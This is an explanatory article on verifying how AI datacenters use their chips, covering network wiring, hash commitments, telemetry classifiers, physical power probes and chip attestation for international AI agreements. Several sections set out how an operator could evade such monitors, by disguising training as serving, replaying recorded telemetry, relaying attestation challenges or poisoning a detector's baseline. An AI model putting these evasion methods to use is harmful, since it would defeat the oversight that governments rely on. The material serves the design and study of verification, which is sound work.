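# Hardware and physical methods for verifying how AI datacenters use their computing power

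## What is to be verified, and how an AI datacenter is wired

Compute verification means checking what an AI datacenter does with its chips without having to trust the company or state that runs it. Most proposals come from researchers who expect governments to want limits on the training or use of powerful AI models, and who doubt that any government would keep to such limits if it had only a rival's promise to do the same. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives reasons for starting with the chips: data and algorithms are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and governments can withhold, and one company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. The board also found that experts disagree widely on whether hardware could settle claims between states. Optimists think suitable hardware could be in production at scale after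 two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think this is impossible.

Suppose a company runs a pod, a group of racks built and wired as one unit, with 256 GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI computing). It declares that the pod serves one named model to customers and does nothing else. The company is the prover, the party that runs the datacenter and makes claims about its use. A regulator or rival state is the verifier, the party that checks those claims without trusting the prover. Baker, Kulp and colleagues took both terms from computer security in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that a state may have to play both roles at once under a treaty.

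Harack and colleagues also separate what a state can learn alone from what it can learn only with the other side's help. Satellite images can reveal a rival's investment in buildings and power supply, but not reliably which computations run inside, so the prover has to take part, though it will be wary. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The verifier would also use its access to steal the prover's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it could.

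### Four questions inside one claim

Baker and colleagues adapted a scheme of the International Atomic Energy Agency to split a claim like the company's into four questions. The first is whether the declarations are accurate, or whether the pod ran a different model from the declared one. The second is whether the declared activity complies with the rules, since a developer can openly deploy a model that lacks a required approval and hope that nobody notices. The third is whether the declarations are complete, since the company may report every customer request faithfully but omit a training job that ran on the pod at night. The fourth is whether the prover has hidden chips, either in a building unknown to the verifier or in an unlisted row of racks inside a known datacenter.

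A verifier who settles all but one of these questions has gained little, because a prover who wants to cheat needs only one gap and will choose the widest. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the overall chance of detection is roughly that of the scheme's weakest part. They acknowledge that this rule of thumb does not account for a prover who spreads small violations over several gaps.

Researchers disagree about how detailed the evidence must be. Baker and colleagues aim at workloads (single jobs, such as a training run or the serving of a model) that occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. A pod of 256 GPUs is well below that size and matters to them only as one of many pods. Cankaya expects that totals, such as the share of computing used for training, will not be enough to enforce rules on which models may run and for what purpose. He therefore designs for much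 more detailed records, which can identify every pass of data through a model. His hardest case is a prover who runs an approved model for a forbidden use, which no total would reveal. But more detailed evidence sends more of the prover's secrets through the verifier's equipment, and a scheme for whole training runs can avoid some of that exposure.

### The wiring of a pod

NVIDIA (2025), the leading maker of AI chips, publishes a reference design for its B200 chips. The design's basic unit matches the company's pod, with 32 machines of eight GPUs each, and fills sixteen racks at two machines per rack. A unit that stands alone has only 248 GPUs, because one machine is left out to make room for network-management equipment. The newer B300 design groups 64 machines instead of 32. Several networks run through these racks, and they differ a good deal in what a verifier could learn from them.

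The scale-up network connects the eight GPUs inside a machine so closely that they work almost as one. Its links run over copper on circuit boards inside the case, so a verifier has no cable to intercept. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026) defines such networks by their high bandwidth per chip and low, predictable delay, and sets no fixed number of chips. The number has grown, and NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD* describes a rack in which 72 GPUs share one scale-up network.

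The scale-out network joins the machines to each other and, in larger installations, to other pods. In the B200 design, every GPU has its own port of 400 gigabits per second, and traffic crosses two layers of switches over glass fibre. A standalone pod needs 12 switches and just over 500 cables for its scale-out network. Designers build this network with training in mind. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which briefly covers datacenters on the ground, describes the pod as the largest unit within which all chips can exchange data at near-uniform speed for training. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports on a datacenter whose engineers doubled each GPU's scale-out bandwidth from the reference design's 50 gigabytes per second to 100. Because the standard wiring has ample bandwidth for training, it doesn't support a claim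 that a pod is used only for serving.

A separate storage network connects the machines to the file servers. It carries datasets, model weights and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training and can be terabytes in size. It also carries the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results so that a served model doesn't have to process the same text twice. NVIDIA specifies at least 40 gigabytes per second for each machine and keeps this network independent of the scale-out network. *DualPath* (2026), a paper on storage bottlenecks in serving, gives the usual reason for the separation, which is that bulk reads and writes would otherwise slow communication between GPUs. Any benefit to a verifier is incidental.

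The management network has two parts. Administrators use the in-band part to install software and schedule jobs, and it also gives the machines internet access. The out-of-band part connects to the control processors that staff use to restart and repair equipment. It uses slow copper ports, and customers have no reason to use it. NVIDIA intends to physically isolate users from these control processors, but in its design the two parts share a layer of switches, where they are separated only by configuration that the prover writes and can change. In the 72-GPU racks, storage and in-band management also share network cards, which further weakens the separation between networks.

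Uplinks carry data between the pod and the rest of the world. Traffic that crosses the datacenter's boundary is edge traffic, which engineers also call north-south traffic. Traffic between machines inside the datacenter is internal, or east-west, traffic. It dominates the bandwidth of modern AI clusters, according to *Cognitive Infrastructure* (2026), a paper on datacenter management. *DualPath* uses "north-south" more broadly, applying it to storage cards too, although data going to a file server may never leave the building.

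How a verifier can record a link's traffic depends on whether the link runs over fibre or copper. On fibre, an optical splitter, a passive glass part, sends a fixed share of the light down a second fibre. In the simplest kind, which Cankaya describes, the maker fuses the glass cores of two fibres together, and an inspector can examine the result with a microscope. On a fast copper link, a network tap (any device that copies or records the traffic on a cable) has to receive the electrical signal and send it on again, so it contains electronics that both sides must worry about.

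| Network | What it joins | What it carries | What a record of it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | GPUs within a machine or rack | Partial results, in training and serving alike | Little without the other records |
| Scale-out | Machines in a pod, and pods with each other | Gradients in training; in serving, mainly the exchanges of a model too large for one machine | Undeclared use |
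| Storage | Machines and file servers | Datasets, weights, checkpoints, cached results | Undeclared use; accuracy, through the weights that a machine loads |
| In-band management and uplinks | Machines, administrators, the outside world | Prompts and answers, software, job schedules | Accuracy and compliance |
| Out-of-band management | Control processors, power strips, switches | Commands and equipment readings | The equipment list; undeclared use, if power readings are honest |

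Prompts and answers cross the edge as readable text, so a verifier with a copy of the declared model can check whether that model would have produced a given answer. The scale-out network carries long arrays of numbers which, as Cankaya notes, mean little until someone matches them with a record of the text being processed. It is also much faster, so recording it costs more. A drawback of the edge is that customers' requests arrive mixed with file transfers, administrators' sessions and other tenants' data. No recording from inside the pod can rule out hidden chips, though an inspector who follows the cables might find one that leads to an undeclared rack.

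### Why training traffic differs from serving traffic

To train a language model, a developer runs text through it, measures the error in its predictions, and computes how a small change to each weight would reduce that error. The full set of these corrections is the gradient. One group of chips would take far too long to process all the text, so developers put a copy of the model on each of many groups and give each group a different share of the text. Each group then computes a different gradient, and the copies would drift apart if each group applied only its own. The groups therefore combine their gradients at every step of training, and all copies make the same change before the next step begins. The amount of data exchanged at each step grows with the number of weights in the model.

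The weights stay fixed during serving, so copies of the model don't need to synchronise as they do in training. One copy can answer a question about tax law while another translates a letter, without the two exchanging updates. Xu and colleagues draw the same contrast between training and serving.

Inside a single copy, however, the chips exchange data constantly in both cases. Developers may split each calculation across several chips, place successive layers of the model on different chips, or spread the model's "experts" (sub-networks, only a few of which process any given word) across chips. In each arrangement, the chips send each other intermediate results while the model runs. A verifier can therefore learn almost nothing from a busy scale-up network. Heavy, regular traffic between machines that supposedly hold separate copies is much more suspicious.

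Xu and colleagues calculate that six B200 GPUs can hold the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, at a common numerical precision. An eight-GPU machine therefore has room for a whole copy and some working memory, and the pod could run 32 copies independently. They estimate that training the same model in 60 days would take about 8,125 of these GPUs. At that rate, a single pod would need more than five years. A verifier therefore has less reason to worry about a pod training a frontier model alone than about one that joins thousands of other GPUs over its external links or trains a smaller model.

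In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose to exploit this difference by limiting the bandwidth of those links. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but an external connection with just enough bandwidth for the text that a served model receives and produces. That text is tiny compared with the gradients of a large training run.

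The contrast is weaker for very large models. Xu and colleagues list an open model, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights alone would fill the memory of nearly four B200 machines, so an honest operator would have a good reason for heavy traffic between machines. Whether traffic is suspicious therefore depends on which model the prover has declared and how it has arranged the model's copies across its machines.

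### Hash commitments

Logs and recorded traffic contain trade secrets and customers' private text, so a prover will not hand them over in full, but it can provide hash commitments instead. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint of fixed length, and with a good function nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. Under SHA-256, a widely used standard, the fingerprint of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

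Suppose that on Monday the pod answers a customer with the single word "hello". The company gives the verifier the fingerprint and keeps the text. On Friday the verifier picks that fingerprint at random and demands the data behind it. If the company produces "Hello", or any other substitute, its fingerprint will not match the one from Monday. In Cankaya's design, a prover that cannot produce matching data fails the challenge. The data goes into a sealed computing environment inside the prover's facility, and only an agreed verdict comes out, so the verifier need not receive the data itself.

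Because the message is so short, the verifier could hash every likely word and look for a match. To prevent this, the company would normally add a long random number to the data before hashing it and disclose the number only when challenged.

A commitment keeps a company from changing a record later without detection, but the company can still commit to a false log and produce that same log when asked. The check therefore depends on who computes the fingerprint and from what data. Cankaya has network taps compute it by hashing the traffic as it crosses the cable. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic to make sure that the taps send out only those hashes.

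### A cheat who must stay hidden

Against a rival state's intelligence services, it may seem that any scheme short of perfect security must fail. Cankaya argues that the demand is too strict, and relies on a model that Aumann and Lindell set out in the cryptography paper *Security Against Covert Adversaries*. A covert adversary is willing to cheat but wants nobody to find out. An open attacker can fail as often as it likes and try again. A prover that has signed an agreement and wants to keep its benefits has to stay undetected every time. As Cankaya puts the condition, deterrence works when

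p × C > G,

where p is the probability of detection, C the cost to the prover of getting caught and G what it expects to gain by cheating.

Random checks can raise p quickly. Suppose the company runs undeclared work during 1% of the pod's recorded intervals, and checking any of those intervals always exposes it. The probability of detection after n random checks is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 63% for 100 checks and 95% for 300. If the company stands to lose ten times as much from exposure as it would gain from the undeclared work, eleven checks are enough to satisfy the condition. A verifier can therefore deter the company while examining only a small fraction of the pod's traffic.

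This calculation depends heavily on the assumption that a check always exposes the cheat. If the prover has found a way to make forbidden work look like permitted work, the same trick may pass all 300 checks. Cankaya notes that a state could build a replica of the verification system and practise attacks on it in secret until one worked reliably. He answers that the attack would still have to get through every layer of defence at once, each time the state used it.

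The verifier also has to establish why a fingerprint failed to match, since the cause may be cheating, a software fault or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. C shrinks if the prover can always blame a malfunction, but false alarms will wreck the agreement if the verifier treats every malfunction as a breach. Cankaya wants both sides to measure the ordinary error rate beforehand and agree on steps of investigation that end in a finding of either fault or malice, but he doesn't specify the steps. The gain from cheating is just as hard to estimate. A state that expected a decisive military advantage from one secret training run might accept odds of being caught that would deter any company.

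### Three kinds of evidence

The company can support its claim about the pod with job schedules, activity logs and counters that measure how busy each GPU is. These software reports are detailed and easy to collect, but they come from programs on machines that the prover controls. A prover able to hide a training run can probably edit the reports too.

Traffic metadata records which machines exchanged data, when, and how much, but not the content. It could show that the pod's 32 machines hardly communicated overnight, as expected if they were running separate copies of a served model. Switches already collect much of this metadata in normal operation, which keeps the cost down. But the switches belong to the prover, so the verifier has to rely on the prover's equipment unless it installs its own counters.

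The remaining kind of evidence comes from physical arrangement or measurement. If no cable joins two groups of chips and nobody can add one unseen, those groups cannot exchange gradients over a wire, whatever their software reports. Other examples are a cap on a link's data rate, a tap on a fibre, and a power meter that the verifier has sealed. Such evidence is harder to forge but often less specific. The UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that add-on power meters and bandwidth monitors could authenticate their own readings but not the computation behind them. For example, a pod with very low-bandwidth external links may be unable to join a large training run but still be serving a model that the company never declared.

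## Software reports and traffic metadata

Datacenter operators already collect much of the data that a verifier would ask for first. They track the power draw, temperature and activity of every chip, because faults and idle hardware cost them money. Engineers call these routine measurements telemetry. If an operator offers its telemetry as proof of what its chips are doing, each figure passes through several programs before reaching the verifier.

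### From the sensor to the verifier

A GPU's power reading comes from a sensor on its circuit board, which NVIDIA designed and the company being verified owns. Even if nobody tampers with the sensor, its readings have gaps. Yang and Adámek (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 GPUs and found that the A100 and H100 sample their power draw for only 25% of the running time. *PowerSensor3* (2025), a paper on an external measuring tool, reports that NVIDIA's GPUs supply a new value only about ten times a second.

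The driver, which lets the operating system control the GPU, passes the reading to a software library called NVML. According to NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide*, monitoring tools use this library to query a GPU's state. NVIDIA wrote both, but the company installs them on machines where it has full administrator rights, so it could substitute a version that returns any number the company chooses.

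A monitoring agent, a small program on each machine, then collects the readings and sends them on. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a system like this for network counters, and power readings could be sent the same way. In their protocol the verifier supplies the agent and the prover installs it, so the verifier doesn't know whether the code it supplied is the code that is running. The agent's readings go to a database on a server that the prover also sets up, which keeps one sample every 15 seconds. The verifier sees them on a live dashboard or in a periodic report and checks them against a limit it has set, but the prover could have changed them at any earlier step.

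NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence service would leave the company being monitored in control of fewer steps in the reporting process. The service is free for owners and users of NVIDIA's datacenter GPUs. Its agent, whose source code is public, sends readings straight to NVIDIA's own cloud, so the company could no longer edit the database. But the company would still install the agent, and NVIDIA announced the service as opt-in. Fleet Intelligence can also check cryptographically that a GPU has genuine firmware and settings, though only on the two newest chip generations it supports. The check does not show whether the company's operating system passes on the power readings unchanged.

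### What the counters can distinguish

Utilisation, the counter operators quote most often, is a poor guide to the kind of work a GPU is doing. NVIDIA defines it as the percentage of the last sample period, at most one second, in which at least one program was executing on the GPU. A small task that runs without pause and a training run at full capacity would both read 100%.

Power draw is a better guide to how much computing the chip does. Training processes each piece of text forwards, as serving does, and then backwards to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari conclude in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) that training needs about three times the energy of serving for the same amount of text. But a verifier who sees only the power draw doesn't know how much text the pod processed.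 The average ratio of calculation to memory traffic can also mislead. Rahman and Tajdari examined 286 ways of running a model without training it, and in 35% of them this ratio fell within the range typical of training.

Memory use is another clue, because a training program must hold gradients and other working values as well as the weights, and it usually allocates this memory soon after it starts. But a serving program can fill just as much memory with cached results, and an evader can reserve memory early to hide the increase. When a job spans several machines, the number of bytes sent between them distinguishes training from serving more clearly. Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured about 1 gigabyte per second between two machines in training and about 10 kilobytes per second in serving. Non-AI work complicates all of these comparisons, because cryptocurrency mining or physics simulation can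 keep a GPU as busy as a language model does. A verifier therefore has to look at how several counters change together over time.

### Recognising training automatically

Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier to distinguish training from other GPU work. They recorded nine NVML counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were serving and 185 were other work such as rendering or mining. They cut the recordings into windows and computed 166 statistics for each, such as the average power draw and how regularly it rose and fell. A random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on the answer, then labelled each window as training or not.

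With 30-second windows, the classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed about 1% of the training windows and wrongly flagged about 3% of the others. If the same rate applied to the company's pod while it was only serving customers, its 256 GPUs would set off about 940 false alarms an hour. The verifier could reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious windows in a row or requiring a higher probability, but would then miss more short bursts of training.

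The classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When Rahman and Tajdari fitted it to eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it made almost no mistakes on undisguised work. A verifier might therefore not need a new classifier for each generation of chips.

The researchers tested the classifier over five rounds against a prover who tries to deceive. In each round, they devised new ways to disguise training, then added the disguised runs to the examples the classifier learned from. Some disguises throttled the chip or imitated cryptocurrency mining, and others placed up to twenty inference batches between training steps. The original classifier recognised only 6% of the training in which the prover varied the GPU's utilisation. Once the classifier had examples of a given disguise, it caught that disguise every time.

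A real verifier will meet disguises it has not foreseen, so the more relevant test left one family of disguises out of the examples the classifier learned from, then measured how often the classifier detected it. The average detection rate was 95.2% for evaders who did not know how the classifier worked, and 92.2% when Rahman and Tajdari included evaders who had studied it. One such evader ran a copy of the classifier and trained only while the copy's estimated probability of training was below 30%. Such tactics initially escaped detection up to 94% of the time. After the classifier had learned from examples of some of them, it detected the unfamiliar ones 43% to 87% of the time.

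The most successful disguise mixed serving with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. LoRA is better suited to adjusting an existing model than to creating a new one, so this gap in detection matters less to a verifier looking for new frontier models than to one trying to stop all further training.

No test used more than eight GPUs or more than one machine. Rahman and Tajdari say the workloads they did not try include serving many users at once, which is what the company says its pod does.

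### Forged readings

All these evaders changed the work on the chip but did not tamper with the readings. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the prover cannot alter the counters or send false ones, which is reasonable for a cloud customer who rents GPUs, but not for the owner of a datacenter. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, point out that the owner's software could report values that no sensor measured, or replay old ones. For example, the owner could record the pod's telemetry while it serves a model, then replay the recording while it trains one. A better classifier would not detect this, because the recorded telemetry does come from serving.

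In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) look for signals that still work when neither the machine nor the GPU can be trusted. They derive these signals from the timing and memory behaviour of computations on the chip instead of relying on the manufacturer's counters. The signals give statistical hints that a GPU is busy, but a verifier would need much more to identify the work.

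### What packet headers can show

Networks send data in packets. Each packet begins with a header that contains its source and destination addresses and usually a port number, which indicates the type of service. Switches can summarise this information in flow records, a common form of traffic metadata.

Flow records can reveal how a training job is set up, provided they have not been falsified. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren et al., 2025) used them to diagnose slow training jobs on a commercial platform whose customers did not disclose their setups. The system first groups GPUs that exchange data, since separate jobs have no reason to communicate. It then looks for the burst of traffic at the end of each training step, when copies of a model combine their gradients. In the evaluation, one minute of records was enough to identify every job and how each had divided its model among the GPUs.

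However, this result doesn't show that the method could find a training job hidden among serving jobs, because the platform was meant for training and its customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. Switches also don't record traffic inside a machine, so Jiang and colleagues used the operator's own map of the cluster to fill in what was missing. A verifier would have to confirm that the map was correct.

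Headers are also easy to falsify, because the sender's own equipment writes them. An administrator can make one machine send packets under another's address, and a gateway can rewrite addresses along the way. IANA, which keeps the official list of port numbers, warns that traffic on a registered port does not necessarily belong to the service assigned to it. The company could send gradients to port 443, the usual port for encrypted web pages. If it also encrypted the contents, nothing readable in the packets would contradict the port number. *The Wire Image of a Network Protocol* (Trammell and Kuehlewind, 2019) explains more generally that two machines with a secret channel between them can agree to change the meaning of the signals that an observer sees.

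Packet sizes and timing are harder to fake if the verifier controls the counter. Trammell and Kuehlewind note that a packet cannot be smaller than the information in it, and that padding or delaying packets to hide a pattern uses up bandwidth and time. A trustworthy byte count therefore limits how much data the packets can have carried, however they are labeled. The cable the data came through is better evidence of which machine sent it.

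### The case for starting with telemetry

Despite these weaknesses, telemetry has practical advantages over every physical method. Every NVIDIA GPU since the Pascal generation of 2016 has the counters that Rahman and Tajdari used, and reading them doesn't measurably slow the work. They contrast this with a more detailed profiling tool that adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time. An operator could begin reporting within days without opening a rack.

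Telemetry also exposes little of the prover's intellectual property, since the counters contain no weights, training data or customer text. But Jiang and colleagues recovered job configurations from it that customers had kept private, and utilisation figures could let a competitor estimate roughly how much business the prover has.

How far the data can be trusted depends on who controls the machines. A cloud provider can rely on telemetry to check its customers because the customers do not control the host machine's operating system or the hardware. A domestic regulator has less direct control but can audit a company and punish false reports, while rival governments have neither safeguard against each other.

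One proposal from 2026 would start with publicly funded computing clusters, which would publish telemetry from real AI runs with labels describing each run. Public projects that train open models have large runs and can label them, whereas frontier developers probably won't label theirs for outsiders and independent researchers lack the scale. One candidate is Switzerland's Alps cluster, which has more than 10,000 GPUs and supports the open model Apertus. A shared archive would let researchers test classifiers on far larger jobs than the eight-GPU runs available so far, and agree on measurement standards before any treaty depends on them.

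The precedent for a volunteer archive of datacenter telemetry is Galmon, a volunteer network that began to monitor Europe's Galileo navigation satellites after they failed for about a week in 2019. But anyone with a receiver can pick up satellite signals, while outsiders see a datacenter's telemetry only if the operator releases it. Nobody was trying to deceive Galmon's volunteers, either. Operators would volunteer the clusters that worry nobody, and a developer might join in order to argue that voluntary reporting is enough. Evaders could also practise on the archive's data. The archive would remedy the shortage of realistic data, which is a good reason to build it, but it would not solve the problem of forged readings.

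### What rivals would have to add

Rahman and Tajdari name three requirements for using their classifier on an untrusted owner's chips. The monitoring program must read the counters by a path that the owner cannot alter, the hardware must sign the readings in a way that makes replays detectable, and the verifier must be able to confirm which monitoring program is running. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add a completeness requirement, under which the prover must attest that the agent covers every link between machines, because accurate reports from some links give no information about the others.

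Alternatively, the verifier can take its own measurements and compare them with the prover's. Rahman and Tajdari tried a simple version of this with a household power meter on a desktop computer. Several disguises made the GPU's readings look harmless but kept the CPU so busy that the parts of the computer other than the GPU drew 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during undisguised work. The wall meter recorded this extra power, but the GPU's counters did not.

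Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200 GPU instead of relying on the prover's counters. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on AI models it had not seen before. LoRA mixed with serving was again the hardest disguise to detect, with detection rates between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change raised detection to at least 98%. Their four disguises also reduced the evader's training speed by 28% to 69%. The verifier needs physical access to the hardware and probably a permanent presence on site.

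*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a similar probe but gave its detector no examples of training. Kimpson recorded the permitted work (serving and idling), and the detector flagged anything that looked different. It found all 188 bursts of training hidden among serving, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. He tested a single GPU with a small model, and his evader did not adapt to the detector.

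This method depends on a recording that contains only permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the prover's own chips. The prover could undermine it by secretly training a model during that session. Kimpson tested this by adding 18 five-second windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold, and the detector then missed every window of a training job running alongside serving. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

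## Hardware attestation and monitoring devices attached to chips

An attestation is a signed statement from a chip about its identity and the software it started with. Because the chip signs it with a secret key, the datacenter's owner cannot forge it as easily as telemetry. The owner could still withhold the statement, but changing it would invalidate the signature. Recent AI chips can already produce attestations, mainly because cloud customers want some assurance before they send private data to another company's machine. A regulator or rival state would need more assurance than these customers do, so several researchers have proposed extra devices that monitor the chip while it runs.

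### How a chip attests to its state

Suppose the verifier wants to check one GPU in the company's pod. When that GPU receives power, it first runs a short program that its maker stored in read-only memory. This program belongs to the root of trust, the part of the hardware or firmware that everyone has to accept as sound because nothing else in the machine checks it. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2025) recommends keeping the root of trust as small and simple as possible. A root in hardware is hard to tamper with, but its maker cannot easily patch a mistake in it.

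The fixed program computes a hash, called a measurement, of the next piece of firmware (the low-level software that runs the chip) before handing over control. That piece hashes the one after it, and the chain can continue into the operating system and the applications. NVIDIA's BlueField-3, a network card with its own processor, puts two measurements in its certificates, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. One covers the hardware configuration and the first piece of changeable firmware, and the other covers the firmware that runs in normal operation.

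The measurements have to stay where later software cannot rewrite them. Many servers use a trusted platform module for this purpose, a small security chip whose registers accept a new value only by combining it with the old one:

R′ = H(R ‖ m),

where R is the register's current value, R′ its next value, m the new measurement, H the hash function and ‖ the joining of two pieces of data. A malicious program that starts late can add its own measurement, but it cannot return the register to the value that an honest start-up would have produced.

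Secure boot, a related feature, makes the chip refuse any firmware without the maker's signature. The chip needs only the maker's public key, which need not be secret but must be protected from overwriting. Attestation is more demanding, as Ruiloba Portilla explains, because the chip has to hold its own private key, and anyone who obtains that key can forge the chip's reports.

The verifier first sends the GPU a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the GPU signs the nonce together with its measurements. Without the nonce, the company could save a good report and submit it again later. NVIDIA's network devices follow SPDM, an industry standard with separate commands for fetching a certificate, issuing a challenge and collecting measurements (NVIDIA, 2025). On Hopper GPUs, the request reaches the chip through NVML and the driver, the same software that carries telemetry,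 according to a developer's post on NVIDIA's forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?* A processor inside the GPU supplies the signed measurements, so a driver that has been tampered with can block a reply but cannot rewrite it.

The verifier checks the signature against the GPU's certificate, confirms that the certificate leads back to NVIDIA, and compares the measurements with a list of approved values. NVIDIA publishes these lists on a public server. According to *NVIDIA Endorsement Distribution API*, a page from the internet standards body IETF, the lists cover GPU drivers and firmware as well as network cards and switches. A measurement missing from the list may indicate tampering or just an unlisted version, so the two sides need a way to settle such cases.

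### What 256 valid replies would prove

For the whole pod, the verifier would send 256 nonces and expect 256 replies from different chips. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the current version of its checking software can report about each GPU. The items most useful for checking the company's claim fall into five groups.

| Result of the check | What the verifier learns | What remains open |
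|---|---|---|
| The signature is valid, and the certificate leads to NVIDIA and is in good standing | A key that NVIDIA certified signed the reply | Whether anyone has copied the key out of the chip |
| The nonce matches | The reply is fresh | Where the chip is |
| The measurements match the reference list | The firmware and driver are versions that NVIDIA published | Flaws in those versions, and which programs ran on top of them |
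| Secure boot is on and debugging is off | The chip is in a protected configuration | Its configuration after the next restart |
| Every reply carries a different identifier | 256 certified identities answered | What any unlisted chips did |

None of the 31 items shows which job the GPU ran. A GPU with approved firmware can either train or serve a model, so the verifier would also need measurements of the programs. These would come from the CPUs, which start the programs and send work to the GPUs. Intel's and AMD's server CPUs can run a program inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that hides code and data from the machine's operator. They can also sign a measurement of what they loaded there. NVIDIA and other vendors sell this protection as confidential computing. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA brought it to GPUs with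 Hopper, with support planned for Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200.

The company and the verifier could then agree on one serving program. The CPU would hash the program before starting it, the program would hash the model's weights before loading them, and the GPU would attest to its own firmware. If every hash matched, the verifier would know, without seeing the weights, that the agreed program had loaded the declared model. Scher and Thiergart propose a similar arrangement for safety tests, in which only code both sides have approved can run and neither side gets access to the other's secrets.

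The agreed program has to be narrow for this to work. If it includes a general-purpose interpreter such as Python, the CPU can measure the interpreter correctly while the interpreter runs a training script that nobody measured. Developers also update their serving software often, and the verifier would have to examine each version before adding it to the list. Baker and colleagues count this among the unsolved problems of on-chip verification. They write that even with trustworthy system software, verifiers still need a way to establish which workload code ran and where the model and data were, despite attempts to disguise them.

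A valid reply also describes the GPU at only one moment. The company could answer a challenge, then restart the machine in its ordinary mode and train a model. Challenges at unpredictable times would make this riskier. The chip could also count its restarts, provided the owner could not reset the count by cutting the power. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for secure memory that would keep its contents without power and that only one designated part of the chip could read or write. This memory could also hold a running record of the kind of computation performed, but researchers still have to find out how to make that record reliable and protect it from tampering.

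A signature also doesn't show that the reply came from the pod. The company could forward a challenge to a genuine, idle GPU in another building and pass back its answer while the GPU in the pod did something else. Some researchers propose timing signed replies to locate chips, which would limit this trick. Nertney and Gilson (2026), two NVIDIA engineers, wrote that the industry still has to work out, among other problems, how to bind separate components into one trusted system so that nobody can relay replies or substitute parts.

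### Attesting to a whole rack

Verifiers would find it easier to treat a rack as one unit than to check dozens of chips and guess how they are connected. NVIDIA has moved toward this with Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. The rack encrypts every data path between these chips, including the scale-up network, and VentureBeat calls it the first platform to offer confidential computing across all of them. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* reports that it also provides hardware attestation. The encryption protects customers, but it would hide traffic from a verifier's network taps.

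The switches and network cards also have to attest, because a GPU's report cannot show whether a switch's firmware has been altered. NVIDIA has added attestation to the switch chip that connects the GPUs in the new rack and to several network cards, including the older ConnectX-7. On some systems, the GPU report can also list the physical connections between each GPU and the switches. A verifier could compare this list with the declared wiring to check whether all the GPUs that returned reports belong to the same machine.

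Attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system is a challenge in itself, according to Nertney and Gilson. Manufacturers implement the standards inconsistently, and the rules for judging a combined report have gaps. Even a perfect report would cover only one rack. Four such racks would hold slightly more GPUs than the company's pod, and a training run could still use all of them together over the scale-out network. To rule that out, the verifier would need to know what software ran in every rack or have separate evidence about the links between racks.

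Machines that combine chips from several vendors need several roots of trust. Intel Trust Authority, a service that checks attestations for customers, verifies reports from Intel CPUs itself. Intel says the service forwards evidence from an NVIDIA GPU to NVIDIA's checking service and includes the answer in its result. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel's service returns an error instead of a result. A machine with AMD CPUs and NVIDIA GPUs would likewise require the verifier to trust both AMD and NVIDIA.

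### Why a rival may reject the signature

NVIDIA designs the GPU, certifies its key and publishes the list of approved firmware, which it signs under its own three-level chain of certificates. It also runs the service verifiers use to check whether a certificate is still valid, and offers a remote service that evaluates the whole report. A verifier can instead evaluate the report on its own computers using NVIDIA's software, but it still depends on the company for everything else.

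If the pod belongs to an American company, a Chinese verifier has to trust that NVIDIA has never given the US government a spare key or approved firmware that reports false measurements. If the pod is in China, the prover has to trust that NVIDIA won't revoke the certificates of honest chips, perhaps on government orders, which would make the pod fail its checks. Even without evidence that NVIDIA has done any of this, both sides have reason to distrust the checks, because they could not detect such interference and NVIDIA operates under US law.

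According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), users of a trusted execution environment have to assume that the chip company's design is secure, although outsiders cannot know all its details. They also have to assume that the factory builds what the designers specified and that nobody leaks the root key during manufacture. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, by Flashbots, a research group that works on blockchain systems, estimates that as many as ten parties may gain access to a chip as it moves through the supply chain.

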